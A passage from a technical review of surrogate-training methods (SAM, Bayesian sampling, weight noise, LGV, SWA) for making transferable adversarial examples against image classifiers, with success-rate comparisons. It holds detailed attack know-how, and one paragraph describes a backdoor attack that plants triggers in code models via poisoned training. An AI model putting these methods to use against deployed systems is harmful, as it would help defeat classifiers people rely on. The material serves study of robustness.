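The SAM versions transferred better to every target, but this does not isolate the effect of SAM because their training differed in other ways. The standard versions were first trained on a much larger dataset and then fine-tuned with strong data augmentation, including mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The SAM versions were trained on ImageNet alone, without that augmentation.

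Augmentation could account for much of the gap. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, applying mixup with a probability of 10% lowered a convolutional surrogate's success rate against a ResNet-50 from 54.3% to 34.7%, and raising the probability to 90% lowered it to 18.5%. They suggest that the usual training recipe holds vision transformers back as surrogates. Measuring SAM's contribution would require training two transformers on the same data with the same augmentation, one with SAM and one without.

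### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly built on the idea of flatness instead of repeating the test of ρ. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack, aiming for a flatter loss peak and a smoother model. It uses the adversarial examples themselves and no additional data. On ImageNet, it improved on the strongest earlier attacks by an average of nearly 5% for convolutional networks and 10% for transformers. Unlike SAM, it can be applied to a downloaded network without retraining. Zheng and colleagues also use a worst-case search like SAM's, but they displace the adversarial image instead of the surrogate's weights.

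*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) extends the idea from images to computer code, using SAM to train the surrogate. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as an odd variable name, that later makes the victim's model misbehave. The attacker lacks the victim's training data and trains the surrogate on public code. The paper argues that flat minima capture patterns common to many datasets instead of the coding style of one. This kind of transfer differs from the one Gubri and colleagues measured, because their surrogates and targets shared a training set.

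The 2023 comparison left out some of SAM's competitors. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues describe Model Alignment, which fine-tunes a surrogate until its predictions agree more closely with those of a second, independently trained network. Another method, Dark Surrogate Model, trains the surrogate on a teacher network's outputs and uses CutMix to combine patches of different images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that CutMix without a teacher made surrogates much worse, so the teacher's outputs may be why the method works. Both methods train the surrogate to agree directly with other networks, while SAM uses only the surrogate's own loss.

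## Bayesian sampling and random perturbation of surrogate weights

SAM gives the attacker one carefully trained network. Another approach accounts for the attacker's uncertainty about the target, which could be any of the many networks that fit the training data. An attacker who samples from those networks can look for a perturbation that fools most of them. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, using a sampling method from Bayesian statistics. Later work showed that even adding random noise to one network's weights gives part of the benefit.

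### The target as a random draw

Two people who train the same architecture on the same images end up with different weights, because training starts from random values and draws its batches in random order. Gubri and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the target's architecture, training set and weight decay, but not its weights. To this attacker, the target's weights are a random variable. Gubri and colleagues assume that it roughly follows the posterior over weights:

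p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct labels of the training set D, and the prior p(w) describes which weights are plausible before we see any data. Weight decay of strength λ on N training images amounts to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(Nλ). Ordinary training minimizes the loss plus weight decay, so it moves toward a single peak of the posterior.

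The best perturbation δ is the one that gives the true class the lowest probability on average over the posterior:

minimize E[ p(y | x + δ, w) ] over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where w is drawn from p(w | D)

An attack on one fully trained surrogate uses a single set of weights instead of this average, so the perturbation can depend on quirks of those weights. If the architecture is also unknown, the attacker averages over several candidate architectures, weighted by how well each explains the data. Gubri and colleagues give the candidates equal weight in their experiments.

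The theory depends on SGD behaving like a sampler from the posterior. Gubri and colleagues cite evidence from Mingard and colleagues that SGD tends to find functions with high posterior probability, but they acknowledge that there is no definitive proof. The attacker wants samples from the distribution of finished training runs, and training many networks independently provides them directly. Gubri and colleagues accept that such an ensemble would be the best surrogate for a known architecture if computation were unlimited. Bayesian sampling approximates it with less computation.

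### One weight sample per attack step

Nobody can compute the average over the posterior exactly, so the attacker draws S sets of weights and uses the loss in place of the probability:

maximize (1/S) · Σ L(x + δ; y, wₛ), summed over the samples s = 1, …, S

The change from probability to loss can affect which perturbation is chosen. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9 on two sampled networks, and another gives it 0.05 on both. The first has the higher average loss, 3.5 against 3.0, but it fools only one of the networks.

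Computing every sample's gradient at every step would multiply the cost of the attack by S. Gubri and colleagues instead shuffle the samples and use one per step:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ; y, wₛ₍ₜ₎)) )

An attack can use one randomly chosen network at each step for much the same reason that SGD can train on small batches. The chosen network's gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the loss averaged over all the networks. A 50-step attack needs 50 gradient computations whether the surrogate has one set of weights or 30.

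I-FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient, so every step changes a pixel by the same amount, however large the gradient. If the step size is ε/10 and 80% of the sampled networks would brighten a pixel, about 40 of 50 steps push it brighter and 10 push it darker, which is more than enough to reach the limit of ε. If the networks split evenly, the pixel mostly moves back and forth. The perturbation therefore favors changes on which the networks agree, and a single network with an enormous loss can't dominate it.

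### Sampling with Langevin dynamics

To collect the samples, Gubri and colleagues use cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD). Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each step of SGD. In its standard form, with L_B for the average loss on a batch and ξₖ for a vector of independent standard Gaussian values, the update is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η · ∇_w[ L_B(wₖ) + (λ/2)·‖wₖ‖₂² ] + √(2η/N) · ξₖ

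The gradient pulls the weights toward a minimum, and the noise keeps pushing them away. With small steps, the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. In a direction where the loss, including weight decay, has curvature c, the weights vary with variance 1/(Nc). Samples therefore differ most along flat directions, so the Bayesian and flatness views overlap.

One such run could stay in a single basin for a very long time. To prevent this, cSGLD divides training into cycles, each of which starts again at a high learning rate:

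- While the learning rate is high, the weights can leave the current basin and find another.
- As the rate falls along a cosine curve, they settle into the new basin.
- In the last few epochs, the algorithm adds noise and saves one set of weights per epoch.

The ImageNet surrogate, a ResNet-50, was trained for five cycles of 45 epochs, with three sets of weights saved per cycle, or 15 in total. The CIFAR-10 surrogate, a 110-layer ResNet variant, was trained for six cycles of 50 epochs, with 30 sets saved in total. Adding the noise increases the computation per epoch by less than 0.02%.

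### Comparison with independently trained networks

Gubri and colleagues attacked independently trained targets with the same architecture as the surrogate. They used I-FGSM with the usual limit of 4/255 per pixel, and also with a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm (its overall length).

| Dataset | Surrogate | Training epochs | Success, L2 limit | Success, per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
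| ImageNet | 1 network | 130 | 65.0% | 57.8% |
| | 2 networks | 260 | 80.4% | 74.3% |
| | 5 networks | 650 | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| | 15 networks | 1,950 | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| | cSGLD | 225 | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 network | 300 | 43.2% | 77.6% |
| | 5 networks | 1,500 | 58.7% | 94.8% |
| | 15 networks | 4,500 | 62.1% | 97.8% |
| | cSGLD | 300 | 92.4% | 92.7% |

On ImageNet, one cSGLD run matches between four and five independently trained networks. According to the abstract, this cuts training computation from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops (one exaflop here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations in total, not per second). This overstates the saving, because 11.6 exaflops corresponds to 4.9 networks trained for 225 epochs each, and the networks in the comparison were trained for only 130. At 130 epochs, they would take about 6.7 exaflops. The paper's detailed results agree with this correction, with computation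 falling by a factor of 2.8 for the L2 attack and 2.5 for the per-pixel attack (from 5.92 to 2.36 exaflops).

The largest gap in the table, for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, is weak evidence about the posterior. Ordinary networks there are so confident that 59% of their input gradients are practically zero, compared with 3% for the cSGLD networks, and those gradients give the attack no direction to follow. The per-pixel results are a better comparison. In those, five independent networks beat cSGLD on both datasets, but with three to five times as many epochs.

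Sampling also helps when the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. Gubri and colleagues held out one of five architectures as the target and used the other four as surrogates. With the same number of epochs, replacing each ordinary network with cSGLD samples raised per-pixel success on ImageNet by 14 to 30 points, depending on the target. On CIFAR-10, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 10. The posterior of one architecture does not formally describe the weights of another, so explaining these gains requires the further assumption that perturbations which survive a change of weights often survive a change of architecture too.

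### Results that do not fit the posterior view

Sampling the posterior more faithfully does not always make a better surrogate. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference method for sampling the posterior of Bayesian neural networks, but it is too slow for all but very small ones. Gubri and colleagues ran it on a network with one hidden layer, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Against a target of the same design, adversarial examples made with the HMC samples succeeded 1.2% of the time under the per-pixel limit, compared with 58.8% for one ordinary network and 61.8% for cSGLD.

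Vanishing gradients probably don't explain this failure, since 86% of gradients from the HMC samples vanished, compared with 78% from ordinary networks. But the HMC run used settings from another group's paper, and its prior may not have matched the target's weight decay. The result is therefore a serious problem for the simplest form of the theory but doesn't conclusively refute it.

An ordinary network also beat cSGLD in one case where surrogate and target shared an architecture, the setting that should suit the theory best. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, attacks from one ordinary network succeeded 48.6% of the time, compared with only 38.7% for cSGLD. Gubri and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 targets and the ordinary surrogates with the same optimizer, Adam, so an ordinary surrogate may have resembled the target more closely than the cSGLD samples did.

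The Langevin noise may not matter much. Snapshot ensembles use the same kind of cyclical learning rate as cSGLD but add no noise and save only one network per cycle. On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues group them with cSGLD and independent training as methods that do well because they visit several separate minima. On CIFAR-10, Fast Geometric Ensembling, which adds no noise and stays around one minimum, overtook cSGLD once it had enough training. The variety and accuracy of the collected networks explain these results better than exact posterior sampling does.

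### A Gaussian around one solution

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) is cheaper when the attacker already has a trained network. It collects weights as SWA does, but fits a Gaussian to them instead of only averaging them:

w ~ N( w_SWA, ½ · (Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank) )

The mean is the SWA average. The diagonal matrix Σ_diag holds the variance of each weight, and Σ_low-rank captures how weights varied together across a limited number of recorded checkpoints. A full covariance matrix for a ResNet-50 would be as large as its Hessian, so SWAG never builds one. After fitting, the attacker can draw as many networks as needed, recomputing the batch normalization statistics for each.

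Gubri and colleagues fitted SWAG on ImageNet by training an ordinary ResNet-50 for ten extra epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. SWAG improved transfer efficiently on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it did not match cSGLD or snapshot ensembles. This suggests that samples around one minimum miss some of the ways independently trained networks differ.

### Random noise on the weights

The crudest approximation needs no extra training. The attacker takes one trained network with weights w₀ and adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight before each attack step:

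wₜ = w₀ + σ · ξₜ

In *LGV*, Gubri and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with σ = 0.005. The attack success rate against another ResNet-50 rose from 45.3% to 60.6%. It also rose against all seven other targets. Against ResNet-152 it rose from 29.6% to 40.5%, but against Inception v3 only from 5.3% to 6.6%.

The noise helps only in a narrow range of σ, and the trace of the Hessian H suggests why. Adding noise of size σ to the weights raises the training loss by about ½·σ²·tr(H) on average. For an ordinary ResNet-50, σ = 0.005 gives a rise of about 0.2. A σ ten times smaller gives a rise of 0.002, so the noisy networks would be almost identical to the original. A σ ten times larger gives a rise of 20, far above the loss from random guessing. The approximation breaks down well before that, but the network would no longer be a useful classifier.

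The right σ also depends on the network, and an attacker has to find it with validation models. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, got the best results at 0.012. (This is a different team from the one that ranked checkpoints by overfitting.)

Noise added directly to the input gradients does not help at any size that Gubri and colleagues tried, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻². They explain the difference with a first-order approximation. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the input gradient with respect to the weights, then

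∇ₓL(x; y, w₀ + σξ) ≈ ∇ₓL(x; y, w₀) + σ · Jξ

Weight noise adds noise to the input gradient with covariance σ²JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of that gradient with respect to the weights. The variance is largest at pixels whose gradient is most sensitive to the exact weights. Updates to those pixels are inconsistent from step to step, while pixels with a stable gradient keep moving in the same direction.

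This can't be the whole explanation. To first order, the average of many noisy gradients is the original gradient, so drawing more samples at each step should cancel the effect. But in later experiments, Li, Guo and colleagues found that more samples per step improved transfer, so the curvature terms that the approximation leaves out must matter. If the loss on an altered image is high only at the exact weights w₀, moving the weights in any direction lowers it. Maximizing the average loss therefore favors an image whose loss stays high at nearby weights.

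### Fine-tuning the network for noise

An ordinary network was never trained to work with noisy weights, so some of the samples around it are poor classifiers. Li and colleagues fine-tune the network to improve them. The natural objective is the average training loss over the noise, but estimating it takes many samples at every step. They replace the average with the worst weight change in a likely region of the Gaussian, and approximate it as SAM does, with a move v of length r up the gradient. The radius r depends on the noise level and on how much of the Gaussian the region should include. The gradient for the fine-tuning step is then

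∇_w L(w) + (1/γ) · [ ∇_w L(w + γv) − ∇_w L(w) ]

With γ = 1, the two ∇_w L(w) terms cancel, leaving the SAM gradient, ∇_w L(w + v). On ImageNet, where r = 1, Li and colleagues use a smaller γ, measuring the second gradient at a distance of 0.1 and extrapolating. Their method is derived from Bayesian statistics but is very close to SAM with a larger neighborhood than l-SAM's, so its gains support the flatness view as much as the Bayesian one.

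The fine-tuning takes ten epochs and does make the sampled networks better. With σ = 0.009 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the worst of 100 samples rises from 90.6% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues then attacked six architectures other than the surrogate's, with a budget of 4/255, and added the components one at a time:

| ResNet-18 surrogate, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 30.5% | 43.1% |
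| With weight noise during the attack | 36.2% | 57.4% |
| With weight noise and fine-tuning | 47.0% | 79.0% |
| With fine-tuning and SWAG sampling | 50.7% | 83.4% |

Noise alone adds 14 points to I-FGSM, fine-tuning adds another 22, and SWAG adds 4 more. The low-rank part of the SWAG covariance made little difference, so Li and colleagues kept only the diagonal. A diagonal covariance ignores correlations between weights and so approximates the posterior only roughly, but it was accurate enough for the attack.

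On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the complete method raised the average success rate over ten targets from 27.7% to 91.3%. Li and colleagues compared it with a standard ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. On seven targets outside the ensemble, the ensemble's attacks succeeded 46.6% of the time, while those from the single fine-tuned architecture succeeded 92.2% of the time. An attacker can gain more from preparing and sampling one architecture well than from combining several ordinary networks.

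Li and colleagues' comparison with cSGLD exaggerates their method's advantage. Against a ResNet-50 at 4/255, they report 97.1% for their method and 78.7% for cSGLD. The cSGLD figure comes from a run shortened to 135 epochs, and the 225-epoch run had reached 90.8%. Against EfficientNet-B0, a less similar target, they report 61.2% for their method and 31.1% for cSGLD, but only the shorter cSGLD run has a published figure for that surrogate-target pair.

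### Adding uncertainty about the input

Targets can also differ in how they resize or otherwise prepare an image before classifying it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, extend the method by adding a random change e to the image as well as to the weights. At each attack step they draw M sets of weights and S input changes and maximize the average

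(1/MS) · Σⱼ Σₖ L(x + δ + eₖ; y, wⱼ)

The fine-tuning now also prepares the network for the worst likely change to each image. Li and colleagues point out that this resembles light adversarial training.

The surrogate in this study is a ResNet-50 and the perturbation budget is 8/255. Half of the ten ImageNet targets are transformers or other non-convolutional networks, which makes them harder to fool, so the averages below aren't comparable with those of the earlier paper, even for the same method.

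| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM on the ordinary network | 20.5% |
| Weight and input noise, no fine-tuning | 45.1% |
| The same, with the input noise fitted to the attack's own steps | 56.4% |
| The earlier method (weights only, fine-tuned) | 56.1% |
| Weight and input noise, both fine-tuned | 65.5% |
| The same, with SWAG sampling of the weights | 75.2% |

The extension helps most against unfamiliar architectures. Success against the vision transformer ViT-B rose from 24.0% with the earlier method to 58.2%, while the earlier method already reached 98.8% against DenseNet-121. On CIFAR-10, the average rose only from 83.4% to 85.5%. The attack also needs much more computation than plain I-FGSM, because with M = S = 5 it averages over 25 combinations at every step instead of using one gradient.

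Varying the two fine-tuning radii separately shows that most of the gain comes from preparing the network for input changes. With both radii set to zero, average success on ImageNet was 47.7%. Fine-tuning for weight changes alone raised it to 55.6%, fine-tuning for input changes alone raised it to 74.3%, and the best combination reached 75.6%. Training the surrogate to tolerate weight changes therefore adds very little once it tolerates input changes. This is evidence against variation in the weights being the main cause of better transfer, although all of these attacks still sampled weights while crafting the examples.

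### Changing the weights during the attack

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) starts from a similar objective, in which other networks of the same architecture are the surrogate with its weights displaced. Instead of drawing the displacement at random, adversarial weight tuning (AWT) computes it for each image. At step t, it takes the loss on the current adversarial image plus the loss on the original one,

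L_AWT(w) = L(xₜ; y, w) + L(x; y, w)

and adjusts the weights with a step much like SAM's:

1. Climb to the temporary point ŵ = w + 0.005 · ∇_w L_AWT(w).
2. Compute the gradient there and move the surrogate's weights downhill: w ← w − 0.002 · ∇_w L_AWT(ŵ).

The surrogate thus learns to classify the adversarial image correctly while the attack is still building it. A perturbation that works only at the original weights loses its effect, so the attack has to find one that keeps working as the network adapts. AWT restores the original weights after each image.

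The full attack also searches for a flat loss peak in input space by averaging gradients from 20 random points around the image. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a large perturbation budget of 16/255, it fooled ViT-B/16 59.0% of the time. PGN, which uses the same kind of input search and was the strongest competitor on that target, reached 49.2%. With a ResNet-101 surrogate, the advantage against Inception v4 was only 0.3 percentage points (82.4% to 82.1%).

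Adding only the weight tuning to other attacks shows its contribution more clearly. With the ResNet-50 surrogate and Inception v4 as the target, it raised the success rate from 43.3% to 48.5% for random input resizing, and from 39.3% to 58.2% for an attack that averages gradients over rescaled copies of the image. The main comparisons cover eight attacks that leave the surrogate's weights unchanged, so they do not test whether tuning the weights for each image works better than sampling them at random.

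AWT computes two extra weight gradients per step, a small addition to the 40 input gradients it already computes. It also needs a separate copy of the weights for each image, so an attacker can't simply process a large batch of images through one shared network.

Chen, Feng and colleagues, who developed AWT, directly tested the idea behind all these methods, which is that an adversarial image transfers because it works across many settings of the weights. If so, its effect on the surrogate should change little when the weights change. They added random noise to a ResNet-50's weights and measured how much its outputs on 100 adversarial images changed. Images whose outputs changed less tended to do more damage to a VGG16 target, with a correlation of −0.64 between output change and damage.

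The same measure does not reliably rank attacks. At the smallest noise level, plain momentum had a better (lower) score than PGN, 0.193 against 0.224, yet it fooled ViT-B/16 only 11.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues blame the small number of noise samples, ten per image. Another possibility is that random noise around one network represents other networks of the same architecture reasonably well but is a much poorer guide to how a transformer will respond.

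## Collecting and averaging weights along a high-learning-rate trajectory

SGD can also find networks near a trained one, and unlike random noise, which treats every direction in weight space alike, it moves the weights in directions that depend on the data. In *LGV* (Large Geometric Vicinity), Gubri and colleagues train an already trained network for a few more epochs at a high constant learning rate, collect weights along the way, and attack the resulting networks. On ImageNet, this raised the attack success rate against a separately trained ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 95.4%, with less than a tenth of the computation used for the original training.

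### Collecting the weights and attacking them

LGV has two stages, collection and attack. The main experiments start from a ResNet-50 that has already trained on ImageNet for 130 epochs, with a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. Collection works like this:

1. Set the learning rate to 0.05, half its original starting value, and keep it there.
2. Run SGD for a quarter of an epoch and save a copy of the weights.
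3. Carry on from the same point until ten epochs have produced 40 copies.

The attack shuffles the 40 copies and uses one per step, as Gubri and colleagues had done with Bayesian samples. After the last copy it returns to the start of the list, so a 50-step attack uses ten copies twice.

Ten extra epochs add 7.7% to a 130-epoch training run. Five epochs give nearly the same success against most targets, and saving two copies per epoch instead of four lowers success only slightly. Unlike weight noise, LGV needs no extra pass over the data to correct the batch normalization statistics, because training already updates them. The attack takes no more computation than one on a single network. Storage is the main added burden, since a ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights and 40 copies at four bytes per weight take up about 4 gigabytes.

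The attacker also needs training data and a network that can be trained further. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) had to leave some published networks out of a large comparison of attacks because those networks had architectures specialized for inference and could not be retrained, as LGV requires.

### Why the learning rate has to be high

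A low learning rate would keep SGD near its starting point. In a valley with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the floor by (1 − ηλ), so the weights stay in the valley only if ηλ is below 2. With a momentum of 0.9, which LGV uses, the limit is 3.8. The starting network's largest Hessian eigenvalue, which is the curvature of its steepest valley, is 558, so SGD should leave that valley once the learning rate exceeds about 3.8/558, or 0.007.

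This calculation is rough because the real loss is not a parabola and SGD is noisy, but it agrees well with the experiments. LGV works reliably at learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and its success drops quickly below 0.005. At 0.05, the training loss jumps from 0.95 to 3.1 in the first epochs of collection, which Gubri and colleagues take as a sign that SGD has left the original minimum. They suggest that at low rates, the collected networks' gradients are still overfitted to the starting network.

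The learning rate can also be too high. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 cuts success against the ResNet-50 target from 95% to 9%, and the surrogate's accuracy on clean images from 67% to 33%. Training does not break down numerically until the rate reaches 50, so an attacker can't rely on an obvious failure to show that the rate is too high. The best rate also depends somewhat on the target, and was 0.05 for the ResNet family but 0.1 for the two Inception networks.

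Gubri later separated the effect of the learning rate from the effect of attacking many networks. He compared LGV with 40 networks collected at the low rate normally used to fit SWAG, and with 40 networks drawn from the fitted SWAG distribution:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 target | DenseNet-201 target | VGG19 target | Inception v3 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 networks, low learning rate | 63.8% | 24.4% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
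| 40 SWAG samples | 63.0% | 24.8% | 20.7% | 6.6% |
| 40 networks, high learning rate (LGV) | 94.7% | 67.6% | 65.0% | 26.2% |

The networks collected at a low learning rate do about as well as random weight noise, which reached 60.6% against the ResNet-50 and 22.7% against VGG19. Nearly all of LGV's advantage over random noise therefore comes from the high learning rate, which lets SGD move farther from the starting point.

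The high learning rate also takes SGD to flatter regions, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 168 for a single collected network and 30 for the average of all 40. The standard deviation across single networks is 127, so some are much sharper than others. In the parabola model, SGD with a learning rate of 0.05 can settle only where the curvature is below 76, and the curvature at a typical collected network is higher. This suggests that SGD is still moving from wall to wall during collection, and that the average lies in a flatter area between the walls. Gubri and colleagues link this flatness to transfer through the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis, although a single collected network usually transfers worse than the starting one.

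The high learning rate reduces accuracy on clean test images from 76.1% for the starting network to 70.8% for the 40 LGV networks together. As with l-SAM, the setting that suits transfer is too extreme for training a good classifier, and the improvement in transfer can't come from a better fit to the data.

### Results on ImageNet

Gubri and colleagues attacked eight targets with 2,000 images per run and a budget of 4/255. They repeated the experiment three times with different images, starting networks and random seeds. Besides momentum (MI) and random input resizing (DI), they tested two methods that alter the surrogate during the attack:

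- Ghost networks (GN) randomly drop internal signals or rescale the network's skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a group of layers. This imitates a varied set of networks at almost no cost.
- The skip gradient method (SGM) weakens the part of the gradient that passes through the layers, here to 20%, so that more of it comes from the shortcuts.

The last column averages their results over all eight targets, including three relatives of the ResNet-50 and Inception v1, which the table leaves out.

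| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception v3 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
| With MI | 53.0% | 22.0% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 28.3% |
| With GN | 63.9% | 24.8% | 24.1% | 6.8% | 33.6% |
| With SGM | 64.4% | 30.7% | 33.6% | 10.7% | 39.0% |
| With DI | 75.0% | 41.6% | 39.7% | 15.2% | 47.1% |
| With SGM, DI and MI | 80.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% | 23.6% | 57.4% |
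| LGV | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

LGV alone beats every combination of the other techniques against every target. Its lead over the best combination is large for most targets but under two points for Inception v3, where three out of four attacks still fail.

The test slightly favored LGV because Gubri and colleagues chose the learning rate using the same eight targets, though with separate images. An attacker without queries could not do this, but it probably matters little because a wide range of rates works. The test also slightly disadvantaged LGV because they chose 50 attack steps to suit the ordinary network, and LGV's success against the Inception targets was already declining by then.

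LGV does even better when the limit applies to the overall length of the perturbation (an L2 norm of 3) instead of to each pixel. Success rises from 22.7% to 79.6% against DenseNet-201 and from 7.9% to 42.8% against Inception v3.

In independent tests, LGV was among the stronger attacks but not always the strongest. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 networks. With ordinary surrogates and targets, LGV was the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, raising the targets' error rate to 98.4%. On ImageNet it ranked fifth, with an error rate of 63.1%. Admix, which blends other pictures into the image during the attack, ranked first with 71.1%. These rates include images the targets misclassify without any attack, about 24% on ImageNet. Three of the four attacks ahead of LGV vary the image while crafting the perturbation, which an attacker could also do with an LGV surrogate. The fourth trains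 a separate network to generate perturbations and beat LGV by less than 0.1 percentage points.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, LGV averaged 58.8% over eight ordinary networks and five defenses, while the Bayesian fine-tuning method of Li, Guo and colleagues averaged 74.1%. LGV reached 97.2% against VGG-16 but 28.0% against a vision transformer. The benchmark's attacks take ten steps by default, so if it kept LGV's rule of one network per step, each attack used at most ten of the collected networks, which may have lowered LGV's scores.

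### Combining LGV with other techniques

Because LGV changes only the surrogate, an attacker can add any of the other techniques to it. Some of them help a great deal and others make it worse:

| Attack on the LGV networks | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception v3 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV alone | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% | 70.9% |
| With MI | 97.1% | 73.2% | 71.6% | 27.4% | 74.0% |
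| With DI | 93.8% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 38.9% | 75.7% |
| With DI and MI | 96.9% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 45.4% | 81.6% |
| With GN | 94.2% | 66.9% | 66.6% | 24.4% | 69.0% |
| With SGM | 86.9% | 60.6% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 66.4% |

Input resizing helps most against the architectures least like the surrogate. Gubri and colleagues explain that architectures respond differently to changes in the image, and that sampling the weights of one architecture does not cover this variation. Momentum adds a few points by smoothing the attack's path.

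However, momentum helps only under the per-pixel limit. Under the L2 limit, it lowers LGV's success against Inception v3 from 42.8% to 31.1% and also weakens the attack on an ordinary network. Input resizing still helps under this limit, raising success against Inception v3 to 59.0%.

Gubri and colleagues suspect that ghost networks and SGM are poor substitutes for sampling nearby weights, and so add nothing to LGV, which samples them properly. Ghost networks fit this explanation, since adding them to LGV slightly reduces success against every target. SGM does not fully fit it, since adding SGM lowers success by 8.5 points against the ResNet-50 but raises it by 6.4 against Inception v3. SGM seems to shift the attack away from what is specific to the surrogate's architecture, which hurts against targets with similar architectures and helps against dissimilar ones.

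Gubri also applied LGV to several independently trained networks at once. The attack averaged one gradient from each network's collection at each step. With one to five starting networks, the LGV collections did better than the same number of ordinary networks. Adding starting networks also improved LGV, so exploring around one solution does not capture everything that separate training runs provide.

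### How much the starting network matters

Starting LGV from a better network makes little difference to the final success rate. In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues ran LGV from an ordinary ResNet-50 and from one trained with l-SAM, and tested both on ten ImageNet targets at 4/255. Without LGV, the l-SAM network is a much better surrogate, with a success rate of 48.8% compared with 17.8% for the ordinary one. After LGV, the two reach 54.7% and 53.5%. With input resizing in place of LGV, the l-SAM network keeps most of its lead, at 72.5% compared with 47.0%.

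Combining LGV and l-SAM gains about one point, which suggests that they mostly overlap, although Gubri and colleagues describe them as complementary. LGV's collection phase uses ordinary SGD at a high learning rate, which may erase much of l-SAM's effect on the weights.

Fenaux and colleagues suggest something similar for surrogates trained to resist adversarial examples, which usually do badly against ordinary targets. With a CIFAR-10 surrogate of median robustness, ordinary targets had an error rate of 91.9% under LGV and 29.8% under the best of the other eight attacks. On ImageNet the corresponding figures were 55.0% and 34.8%. Fenaux and colleagues believe that LGV's extra epochs, which include no robust training, make the surrogate more like an ordinary network again.

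They did not report how robust the surrogates were after collection, which would have tested this directly. The result also varied widely between surrogates on CIFAR-10. The error rate with LGV was only 52.0% when it started from the least robust of the three defended networks they tried, and 95.5% from the most robust.

### Averaging the end of ordinary training

An attacker who can store only one network can average the collected weights. To see why this might work, write w̄ for the average and J for the matrix of derivatives of the input gradient with respect to the weights. For a copy wₖ close to w̄,

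∇ₓL(x; y, wₖ) ≈ ∇ₓL(x; y, w̄) + J · (wₖ − w̄)

The differences wₖ − w̄ add up to zero, so the last term disappears when the attacker averages over all the copies. To first order, attacking the average network is therefore the same as attacking the whole set. In *LGV*, attacks on the average of the 40 copies succeed 50.3% of the time over the eight targets. This is more than twice the rate for the starting network but well below the rate for the full set.

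Ordinary SWA surrogates gain far less. *Going Further* averaged the weights from the last quarter of a standard training run, which raised the success rate to 20.8% on ImageNet and 60.3% on CIFAR-10, three to four points above full SGD training. That is slightly better than early stopping on ImageNet but about ten points worse on CIFAR-10.

Gubri and colleagues explain the small gain by pointing out that SWA stays in the basin that SGD has already reached. They rely on Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, who count two networks as sharing a basin if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights:

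w(a) = (1 − a) · w₁ + a · w₂, for a between 0 and 1

Kaddour and colleagues checked this on an image classifier for CIFAR-100 and a network that summarizes code. In both cases, they found no barrier between the SWA network and the ordinary one, but a high barrier between the SAM network and the ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, SWA also cut the largest Hessian eigenvalue by a factor of about 2.5. In *LGV*, averaging the collected weights gave an eigenvalue 19 times smaller than the starting network's, though on a different dataset and architecture.

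Staying in one basin may not be what limits SWA. Gubri and colleagues measured the loss along the line through the LGV average and its starting network, and described a steep rise just beyond the starting network but no barrier between the two. By Kaddour and colleagues' definition, the LGV average may therefore share a basin with its starting network and still be a much better surrogate. The jump in training loss during collection shows that SGD left the bottom of the original minimum, but not that it crossed into a separate basin.

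The learning rate offers a simpler explanation. By the last quarter of the standard schedule, both cuts have reduced the rate to 0.001, one fiftieth of LGV's. The weights then change little, so their average stays close to the final network. Izmailov and colleagues designed SWA for a cyclical or high constant rate for this reason. They note that people often keep a running average of the weights while the learning rate decays, which smooths the path of SGD but performs about the same as ordinary training.

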